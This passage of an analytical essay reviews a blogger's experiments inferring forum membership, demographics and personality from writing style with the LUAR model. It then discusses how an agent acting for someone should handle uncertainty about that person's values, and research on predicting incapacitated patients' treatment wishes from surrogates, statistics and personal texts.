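philosophybear went on to ask whether style shows more than identity. Reddit consists of thousands of forums on particular subjects, and the experiments tested whether LUAR's numbers could show which forum a person used. For each forum the sample was usually about 300 people. The text came only from what they had posted elsewhere, since otherwise the program could have recognised donors by their talk of kidneys. For the donors the blogger also removed posts from medical forums, and for the socialists posts from political ones. A statistical formula learned from four fifths of the people and was then tested on the rest.

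The results are given as an *AUC* ("area under the curve"). For a program that tells donors from casual posters, for example, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen donor a higher score for being a donor than a randomly chosen casual poster. If two donors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two casual posters score 0.6 and 0.2, the donor has the higher score in three of the four donor-poster pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect program would get 1.

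| Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|
| Socialists and casual posters | 0.88 |
| Socialists and conservatives | 0.85 |
| People on a forum for obsessive-compulsive disorder and casual posters | 0.85 |
| Kidney or bone marrow donors and casual posters | 0.83 |
| Kidney or bone marrow donors and volunteers | 0.81 |
| Coffee drinkers and tea drinkers | 0.76 |
| Kidney donors and bone marrow donors | 0.57 |
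| People on the Sydney forum and people on the Melbourne forum | 0.54 |

The experiment predicted whether someone used a forum for kidney donors, not whether they had donated. Donating a kidney is a sacrifice that nobody infers from a person's prose style, so it is a much more independent criterion than another reader's opinion. philosophybear points out that forum use also depends on how people see themselves, whether they happen to find the forum and whether they fit in there. Most donors may never post in such a place, and they may write quite differently from those who do.

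The program separated donors from volunteers almost as well as it separated donors from casual posters. Volunteers are presumably generous too, so the program must have detected something besides generosity, though generosity may be part of it.

Demographic differences could account for a lot of it. Suppose three quarters of one forum's users are under 30, compared with one quarter of another's. A program that could detect only whether someone was under 30, and guessed at random when two people were in the same age group, would have an AUC of 0.75. The result for coffee and tea is 0.76, and few people would say that this choice reflects their deepest values. LUAR does detect some demographic facts, since it distinguished male from female bloggers with an AUC of 0.84. The low score for Sydney and Melbourne also fits this explanation, because the two cities have similar demographics.

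philosophybear doubts that age and gender differ enough between the forums to explain the results, and suspects that even a long list of facts such as education, religion and occupation wouldn't explain all of them. The experiments had no such facts to control for, though, and the blogger accepts that demographics could be the main cause.

A biographer can still use a demographic clue. If the spelling in the emigrant's letters places him among the Pietists of Württemberg, a strict Protestant movement, she can start from what Pietists generally valued. This gives her a better initial estimate of his values, but it would mislead her if he had emigrated to get away from the Pietists.

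Of these groups, the socialists come closest to providing a test of values, because political views are related to what people value. Their posts about games or cooking apparently contained enough information to distinguish them from conservatives. But this shows only which of two groups a person resembles, and people join the same movement for different reasons. For example, one socialist may care most about equality, and another about the approval of socialist friends.

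A high AUC also doesn't mean that the program can find donors in the general population, because the groups it compared were of similar size. If the scores in both groups are bell-shaped and equally spread out, an AUC of 0.83 means that a cutoff halfway between the two averages would catch about 75 percent of donors and wrongly flag about 25 percent of everyone else. If one Reddit user in a thousand had donated, only 0.3 percent of the people flagged would be donors. That is three times the rate among all users, which might be useful to an insurer but wouldn't help a biographer decide whether a particular man was a donor.

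However, these results are probably well below what is possible. LUAR is designed to identify authors, not their characteristics. Also, after finishing the experiments, philosophybear found that a better statistical formula raised most of the scores by about 0.025.

### Victorian authors and their reputations

The most striking results in Project Hyperion concern 199 English-language authors born between 1830 and 1880. For most of them, the blogger took fifteen passages from each of twelve books, or almost 20,000 words per author. The blogger then used one program, LUAR, to describe the style of the passages and another to describe their meaning.

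None of these authors took a personality test, so the blogger had Claude Opus 4.8 rate them on the HEXACO scale, which measures honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Claude based its ratings on its existing knowledge of the authors. The blogger then fitted a regression relating the descriptions of the prose to Claude's ratings for nine tenths of the authors, and used it to predict the ratings of the rest.

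After a correction for unreliable measurement, the predictions explained 68 percent of the variance in emotionality, equivalent to a correlation of 0.82. For the narrower traits that make up the six scales, the median was 42 percent. These figures are far higher than any in the studies that compared people's writing with their own questionnaire answers. In a note added later, philosophybear says the corrected figures are substantially too high for most traits. The correction treated differences between an author's books as random error that would average out over an unlimited number of books, but each author wrote a limited number.

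Even with the right correction, the criterion would be circular. Claude's ratings of these authors draw on their books and on biographies by people who had read those books. Suppose a shy, placid man wrote passionate novels. If readers assumed he was passionate and his biographers repeated it, Claude's rating would reflect that assumption. Software that detects passionate prose would then match the rating, though both would be wrong about the man.

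Claude's ratings had a reliability of about 0.98, meaning it gave almost the same rating each time, just as two panels of Jenny's readers would agree with each other. This consistency doesn't show that the ratings are accurate. Correcting for unreliability doesn't show it either, because the correction deals with random noise and not with a mistake that the ratings and the prose share. If 40 percent of the variance in the ratings came from false impressions that readers had formed from the novels, software could explain up to 40 percent of the variance without detecting anything true.

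philosophybear raises this objection and found some evidence for it. When Claude had to give reasons for its ratings, it referred to the authors' writing much more often for emotionality than for honesty-humility. The predictions also explained almost a quarter less of the variance in emotionality once Claude had reasoned about it, while those for honesty-humility were unchanged. The blogger suspects that reasoning made Claude think more about the life and less about the prose. A third program, which describes style in ordinary words, points the same way. The authors whom Claude rated as emotional tended to write whimsically and to express feelings through metaphor, and these are just the habits that would lead a reader to call a novelist emotional.

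The ratings can closely follow an author's reputation. For example, Claude placed the novelist Eden Phillpotts at the 59th percentile for honesty-humility, although he allegedly abused his daughter. philosophybear thinks the allegation came out too late to change what biographers generally said about him.

The same method also predicted facts that don't depend on a writer's reputation. It explained about 37 percent of the variance in dates of birth, again after a correction, and distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.89. Biographers don't infer a novelist's date of birth from the mood of the novels, so these results are sound evidence that software can learn something about a writer from prose. But emotionality is much harder to define than a date of birth, and it would be odd if it were also much easier to infer from prose.

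The blogger also tried to predict Reddit users' self-reported personality types from their posts, with weak results. Limitations in the data may explain this, since the users had written only about 2,500 words each, half of their comments were no longer than 21 words, and the personality test is a poor one. Still, the method predicted readers' judgments well and writers' self-reports badly, which is what one would expect if it mostly detects the impression a text makes on readers.

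philosophybear cites a meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues that fits this pattern. It found that word counts predict personality far better when other people rate it than when the writers rate themselves. Other people may simply be the better judges. But they may also judge by the same outward signs that the software counts.

A better study would use a criterion independent of the books. philosophybear suggests asking living writers direct questions, such as how much they give to charity in a year. For the Victorians, a researcher could use wills, account books, or descriptions by people who knew an author before he published anything. The blogger also proposes comparing Claude's ratings with those of literary scholars, but this would show whether Claude reports the scholars' opinion correctly, not whether the scholars are right.

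### How much information a person might take

The name Project Hyperion comes from a novel by Dan Simmons in which advanced intelligences reconstruct the poet John Keats from his writings. The blogger philosophybear hopes something like this will be possible one day, and estimates that everything that matters to whether the result is really Keats could be described in about a million bits. That is the length of the shortest possible description, assuming full knowledge of how people in general work. The blogger says the figure comes from rough calculations and doesn't defend it.

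The estimate is more detailed for memories. McAdams and colleagues asked people several times for ten important memories, and on average 1.72 of the ten from the first occasion came up again on the last. This overlap can be used to estimate how many important memories a person has, just as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in the next catch. If a person has *N* important memories and names ten at random each time, the expected overlap is 10 × 10 ÷ *N*, so *N* is 100 ÷ 1.72, or about 58. philosophybear raises this to 500 to include less important memories and allots 200 bits to each, for a total of 100,000 bits.

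However, people don't name memories at random. If they mention a few favourites nearly every time, the overlap will be large and the formula's estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if they come to see their lives differently between interviews. The blogger mentions the second problem, and the increase to 500 leaves a wide margin for the first.

About 350,000 words by Keats survive, and storing them takes some six million bits. English text is so repetitive that, by a common estimate, each character carries only about one bit of new information. The whole corpus would therefore compress to roughly two million bits, mostly about wording and subject matter. Keats's genome, other people's accounts of him and knowledge of his period would add more, and the blogger thinks tens of millions of bits of useful information may exist in all.

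Comparing totals can't show whether Keats is recoverable, because the record may repeat some facts a hundred times and omit others. philosophybear makes this point and accepts that some psychological facts might leave no detectable trace in a trillion words.

### Whether what matters most shows most

philosophybear has an answer to this worry, called "Keats's correlation". The more something influences a person's behaviour, the easier it is to detect in their writing, and the more it matters to who they are. If this is right, the facts that leave no trace are mostly ones we can afford to lose.

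A good argument for this is that a value, by definition, guides choices across many situations, so it has many chances to affect what someone writes. A man who cares intensely about money will mention prices when he describes a wedding, a sermon or a view. Each remark is weak evidence, but chance remarks average out over thousands of pages. Hiding such a concern would take constant effort, which might itself be noticeable. As the blogger puts it, "If something is guiding you or eating away at you, you will show it." The Reddit experiments give this some support, since socialists were recognisable even when they weren't writing about politics.

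A record may show that something matters to a person without showing why. More letters home would make it clearer that the emigrant's family was central to his life, but not whether he loved them or wanted their approval. Keats's correlation holds for whatever influences the recorded behaviour, but some of what matters most about a person would influence only how they acted in situations that never arose.

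People also have the strongest reasons to hide some of the things that matter most to them. A gay novelist in Victorian England could write freely about his taste in wine but risked prison if he was open about whom he loved. The blogger could reply that love would still show in his novels, and warns that software is making it easier every year to expose closeted people from their writing. Love might show in the novels, but a program can learn the signs of concealment only from writers whose secrets came out some other way, and those who hid theirs best may have written differently.

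People may also have no reason to mention something they value when it seems secure. This may be why the man in the chat study who rated his country's stability so highly never brought it up in weeks of conversation. If there had been a coup during those weeks, he might have written mostly about that.

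## Acting for someone whose values are only partly known

Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has to choose even when that person's motives are unclear, whereas a biographer can leave the question open. Suppose an emigrant lets an AI agent handle his money. From years of his messages and payments, the agent has narrowed his values down to two possibilities. Either he puts his family's welfare above their approval, or he does the reverse. His sister then asks for money to leave home against their father's wishes. The agent could send it, refuse, or offer her a small loan that the father would tolerate.

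| Action | Score if he puts their welfare first | Score if he puts their approval first |
|---|---|---|
| A: send the money | 10 | −10 |
| B: refuse | −10 | 10 |
| C: offer a small loan | 4 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability of the first profile, sending the money scores 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average. This beats the loan, which scores 4, only when *p* is above 70 percent. Refusing beats the loan only when *p* is below 30 percent, so the loan is best in between. An agent that acted on the more probable profile would never offer the loan, because the loan isn't the best action under either profile. At 60 percent, the agent would send the money and score 2 on average instead of 4.

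If the agent first asks him which matters more, it loses 1 point for the delay and the bother, and scores 9 whichever profile is true. Sending the money without asking does better only when *p* is above 95 percent, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is between 5 and 95 percent. The ambiguity matters, and asking helps, only because the two profiles call for different actions.

If he can't answer, the agent has to settle for the loan for any *p* between 30 and 70 percent, and at even odds it scores 5 points less than if it could ask him. It could ask a friend of his instead, which also takes 1 point off the score. Suppose the odds are even and the friend is equally reliable under either profile. A friend who is right 80 percent of the time raises the average score to 6, or 5 after the deduction for asking, which is slightly better than the loan. Asking doesn't help if the friend is right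 less than 70 percent of the time, because the loan would still be the best action whatever the friend answered.

These thresholds depend on scoring both profiles on the same scale, and a person's choices don't determine that scale. If everything in the second profile mattered half as much to him, its scores would be −5, 5 and 2, and sending the money would beat the loan at 54 percent or higher.

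### Choosing what does least badly

An agent may also have no sensible way to choose a value for *p*. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes a rule for this case. The agent works out how far each action could fall short of the best one under every reward function that fits the evidence, then picks the action whose worst shortfall is smallest. Sending the money or refusing could each fall 20 short, but the loan can fall only 6 short, so the agent offers the loan. Most existing methods pick any one reward function that fits the evidence and act as if it were true, which here would risk a shortfall of 20.

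In one experiment, a simulated woman called Alice values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The program has six pieces of evidence about her values, such as which of two routes she prefers. Reward functions that fit all six put the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02, so the evidence doesn't show which direction she prefers. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence could be wrong by as much as 1.64.

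The rule therefore also shows how bad the worst case is. If the worst case is unacceptable for the purpose, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence or, if no more is available, accepting a weaker guarantee.

The rule makes the agent too cautious. Because it ignores probabilities, the agent would offer the loan even if it were 99 percent sure that the emigrant put his family's welfare first. Sending the money would then score 9.8 on average, and the loan only 4. One far-fetched profile is enough to rule out a good action. Someone has to exclude the absurd profiles first, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that they can't do this from behaviour alone.

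*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls worst-case methods potentially "overly conservative" and proposes averaging over the reward functions that fit. The agent can do this by acting on the average reward function. With equal weights, that function gives 0 to sending the money, 0 to refusing and 4 to the loan.

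Averaging requires weights, and neutral ones are hard to choose. Suppose the agent had split the first profile into three versions that differ only in which relative he loves most. Giving all four profiles equal weight would raise the probability that he puts welfare first from 50 to 75 percent, and the agent would send the money. Lazzati and Metelli show that a popular choice, equal weight for every reward function within fixed limits, similarly makes some behaviour more probable than other behaviour before the program has observed anything. Their own weights remove this bias, which makes sense for a robot's task when nobody knows anything else about it. For a person, an agent would usually do better to start from what people in general want.

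### What to record or ask

An agent can collect evidence while the person is still able to answer questions. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how useful different kinds of evidence are. They used data from people who had answered political survey questions, or had judged whether comments were hateful or chatbot conversations were toxic. One language model read some of a person's ratings and wrote a *value profile*, a list of values and beliefs the person might hold. A second model then predicted the person's other ratings from the profile, from the ratings the first model had read, or from demographic facts.

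The researchers measured the information in each kind of evidence by how much it improved on the predictions of a model that knew nothing about the person. The table shows this as a share of the information in the full set of examples, which had up to 32 ratings per person, or 16 for toxicity.

| What the model had | Political opinions | Hate speech | Toxic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 81% | 4% | 2% |
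| One example rating | 15% | 20% | 24% |
| Four example ratings | 51% | 59% | 63% |
| Eight example ratings | 74% | 87% | 85% |
| Written profile | 74% | 76% | 71% |

Demographic facts did well only on political opinions, mainly because they included political ideology, which provided 58 percent by itself. Sex and income provided about 1 percent each. On a fourth large dataset, of moral judgments, profiles kept 94 percent of the information, but each "rater" was a single value, right or duty, which is much easier to describe than a person.

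None of this evidence made people very predictable. Using all the examples raised accuracy from 52.0 to 62.3 percent on political opinions and from 70.5 to 76.3 percent on hate speech.

The figures are a reason to record how someone judges concrete cases that resemble the decisions an agent may have to make. Eight such judgments were at least as useful as a written profile based on the whole set. The advantage of a profile is that the person can read and correct it, which may be necessary. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several sets of values can support the same ratings and that the first model may pick one arbitrarily. They also suggest using the models to find the questions that would reveal most about someone's values. For the emigrant, a question about his sister and his father would be more useful than records of another year of payments.

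The researchers also tried to predict the reasons people wrote for their opinions. Examples of a person's earlier reasons helped, but profiles and demographic facts made no significant difference. The examples may have helped partly by showing each person's writing style, since some people began every answer with the same phrase. The dataset was small, so this test is weak evidence about letters and diaries.

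### Patients who cannot speak

Doctors often have to treat people who can no longer say what they want. Many legal systems then ask a relative for a *substituted judgment*, the decision the patient would have made. Patients can leave instructions in advance, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people don't, and that the instructions often don't cover the situation that arises.

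Researchers test how well relatives know a patient's wishes by asking patients what they would want in imagined situations and asking the relatives to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives. The relatives were correct in about 68 percent of cases. Relatives chosen by the patient were no more accurate than those the law would appoint.

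The three researchers then compared relatives with a simple rule based on what most Americans want, which used no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the relatives 78.4 percent. Both figures are above 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

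*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, shows that relatives can often predict a patient's choice correctly while doing little better than chance. Relatives agreed with patients 76.5 percent of the time overall. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right in 96 percent of cases, but 97.5 percent of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Across the four scenarios, agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

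The evidence is less clear on whether talking beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that such discussions only make relatives less likely to answer that they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies of dementia and similar conditions, where the median agreement was 71 percent. In two of these studies, from the 1990s with 50 and 60 pairs, relatives predicted better if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient talk about values. A general conversation about values, like a written record, may not cover the situation that later arises.

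### Predicting a patient's wishes from personal texts

Shalowitz and colleagues suggested refining their rule with data on which groups want which treatments. Critics objected that relying on statistics about other people doesn't respect a patient as an individual. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded by proposing to train a language model on data from the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and interviews. Doctors and relatives could then ask it what the patient would have wanted. The proposal drew fifteen replies in one journal alone. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer the objections in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

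Several critics argue that social media posts show a curated version of a person. Earp and colleagues reply that people may also present themselves favourably in an advance directive, and that interviews or questionnaires could replace the posts. An interview about medical wishes would probably be much better evidence than old posts, but suggesting one concedes a good deal, because it means asking the patient while the patient can still answer.

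Starke and Jox worry that the model would fall back on the views most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better training could solve. But it is a serious problem, because a personal predictor is most useful for patients with unusual wishes. In one American survey, 75 percent of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The simple rule already predicts those people's wishes correctly, so a personal predictor has to identify the others. The best simulations by Park and colleagues reproduced only a little over half of people's unusual survey answers.

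Earp and colleagues cite the earlier version of that study as a reason for optimism, writing that an accuracy of about 85 percent would be much better than that of most relatives. But that figure is the accuracy divided by how consistently people repeated their own answers. The raw accuracy was about 69 percent, close to the 68 percent for relatives, although the questions were very different.

Another objection is that nobody can check a prediction with a patient who can't speak. Earp and colleagues agree but point out that this applies equally to relatives' predictions. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. The predictions could then be compared with what those people say shortly before they lose it and after any recovery. Researchers should also report how accurate it would be to predict the most common answer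 for everyone, as they should when testing any simulated persona.

The philosopher Schwan asks whether the model should predict what patients would choose or what fits their values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. If a man refused an infusion only because he was terrified of needles, they would not want the model to refuse it for him. This is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, since correctly predicting his refusal would count as an error. Someone also has to decide that his fear is an obstacle to his values and not one of them. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and it can't be inferred from his emails.

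As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not completed and formally tested a prototype. The nearest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke, Jox and colleagues trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One model used demographic facts, one used the kind of information found in health records, and one used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than a person's partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. None used letters, emails or posts, so the study doesn't show what personal texts would add.

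Ballantyne and Style suggest a more promising use, in which the model could draft an advance directive for the person to check and edit while still well. The person can then be asked whether the model's inferences are right, and in the emigrant's case asking was worthwhile at almost any odds. The person would need to read the draft critically. Yun and colleagues found that their model tended to overestimate how much people valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition, yet 13 of their 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. A draft with the same bias might put too much weight on a patient's independence and too little on religious custom.

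### The age of the record

Even a directive that was accurate when the patient signed it can become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed the same over time, but about 30 percent of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

A change on that scale could alter the agent's decision about the emigrant's sister. Suppose his old messages make it 80 percent likely that he put his family's welfare first when he wrote them, and there is a 30 percent chance that his priorities have reversed since. The probability that he puts welfare first now is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The two actions are equally good at 70 percent, so the agent should offer the loan instead of sending the money. Even if the messages had left no doubt, the probability would be only 70 percent.

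The 30 percent figure concerns choices about treatment, and values probably change less. In Schwartz's theory, values are fairly stable through life, and someone who learns what a ventilator is like can change their mind about it while still wanting the same things from life. But an agent that relies on this stability also has to work out which treatment now serves those values, and a mistake there could be as harmful as misjudging the values themselves.

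When a patient can no longer make decisions, the relevant wishes are usually those they held just before losing that ability. A man who wrote at 35 that he would never want to live in a wheelchair may have felt differently at 70, after ten years in one. More letters from his thirties would not show whether he changed his mind, but one remark from the last year before his memory failed might.
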